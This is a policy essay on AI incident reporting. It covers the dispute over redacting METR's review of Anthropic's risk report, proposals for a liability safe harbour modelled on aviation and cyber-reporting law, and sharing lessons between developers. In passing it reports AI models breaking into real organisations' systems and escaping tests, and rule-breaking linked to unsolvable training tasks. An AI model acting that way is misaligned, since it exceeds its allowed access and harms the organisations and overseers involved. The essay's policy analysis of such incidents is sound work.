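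METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and also says the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. When a figure is that close to a threshold, the public version should give the estimate and its uncertainty.

On 4 December, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused to give a British House of Commons committee METR's unredacted report, saying it could speed up other AI developers. White, who heads Anthropic's UK business, accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

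Byrne has the better argument. The risk of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a few legislators who promise confidentiality. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but it could address that by having the legislators read the report in a supervised room.

A competitor would learn almost nothing from the number of runs behind a replay result in an incident report. If the developer in the delivery case published only that removing the reward "had no clear effect", readers couldn't tell whether it had run 100 replays or 1,000. A regulator should reject redactions of this kind.

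### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour reduces the liability of a company that reports promptly and candidly. GovAI recommends that governments pilot one. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper from the AI policy institute IAPS, proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith.

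The argument for a safe harbour is that a developer's lawyers will remove frank sentences from its report if those sentences can be used against it. Officials would then lose information they might never find otherwise, because the developer usually decides what to write before anyone else knows what happened. Developers did disclose several serious incidents in 2026 without a safe harbour, so fear of liability doesn't prevent all reporting. But some of those accounts came late or left out earlier warnings.

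American crash investigation offers a limited precedent. Federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over that accident, so the agency can state a probable cause without deciding who is liable. The bar doesn't extend to criminal trials, and the agency's rules still let courts use its investigators' factual reports. Victims and their families can also still sue, as the family of the driver killed in the Mountain View crash did. Tesla settled that lawsuit in 2024.

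The crash rule protects the investigators' report, not the manufacturer's own documents. An AI law that copied this rule exactly would protect a regulator's findings but not the developer's notice, which is the document lawyers worry about most.

Aviation also has a scheme for less serious events. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* describes how US pilots can send safety reports to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, and how NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees them. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. This scheme is a closer model for AI near misses, which may have no victim to compensate.

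The main objection is that victims and prosecutors lose evidence. Suppose the delivery company sues because the developer knew about the gap in its gateway before the break-in. The developer's report may be the only clear record of this. If the company can't use the report, it may have to search thousands of internal messages for the same fact, and a small company may give up. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) favours "liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbor" as the backstop for a developer's other obligations. On this view, a broad safe harbour would weaken the main incentive to prevent serious incidents.

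Lawmakers can meet much of the objection by protecting the report but not the evidence behind it. Congress did this in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Under that law, the report and any documents created solely to prepare it cannot be used as evidence in court, but plaintiffs and prosecutors can still obtain logs, messages and anything else that existed for another reason. Victims would still be unable to use the report as a ready-made account of the incident, so an AI incident law could require the developer to send each victim a factual notice that is admissible in court.

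A pilot could start with near misses and incidents that injured nobody. A developer that reported within 72 hours of detection would face lower regulatory fines, and nobody could use its report in a damages suit. It would still have to compensate anyone it had harmed, and it would lose both protections if it lied, left out something important or destroyed records. After two years, officials could check whether developers were reporting more events, and reporting them sooner, than before the pilot. If they weren't, the government could end the pilot, and victims would have lost little.

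### Sharing lessons between developers

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026, so a lesson from one company's investigation would probably be useful to the others. GovAI points out that the EU's reporting regime doesn't require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry.

The state laws don't provide for sending incident reports to other developers either. California can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and New York can pass them to other government bodies. The annual summaries may arrive a year after the incident, so a developer whose test has the same flaw could have an identical escape in the meantime.

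Developers can share information voluntarily, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Little is public about how they use the agreement. The Forum also warns against treating information sharing and incident reporting as the same thing, since a channel designed for both may not work well for either. That concern about channels is fair, but a regulator can still use what it learns from a report to issue a separate warning.

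Competition gives developers a reason to keep quiet. If a company discloses a flaw it found in a common training method, its rivals benefit from work it paid for. Lawyers may also worry that regularly sharing information with competitors could breach competition law. However, developers can share many safety lessons without revealing much. For example, a developer can report that unsolvable training tasks were associated with rule-breaking without publishing the tasks or the rest of its training method.

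Article 78 of the EU AI Act doesn't restrict the authorities' right to issue warnings. The AI Office could therefore send developers an anonymised technical warning as soon as it understands a failure, and ask each to confirm that it has checked for the same flaw. The American aviation regulator can go further and order every operator of an aircraft type to correct a known defect. An AI law could start by requiring developers to report the results of their checks within, say, 30 days of a warning.
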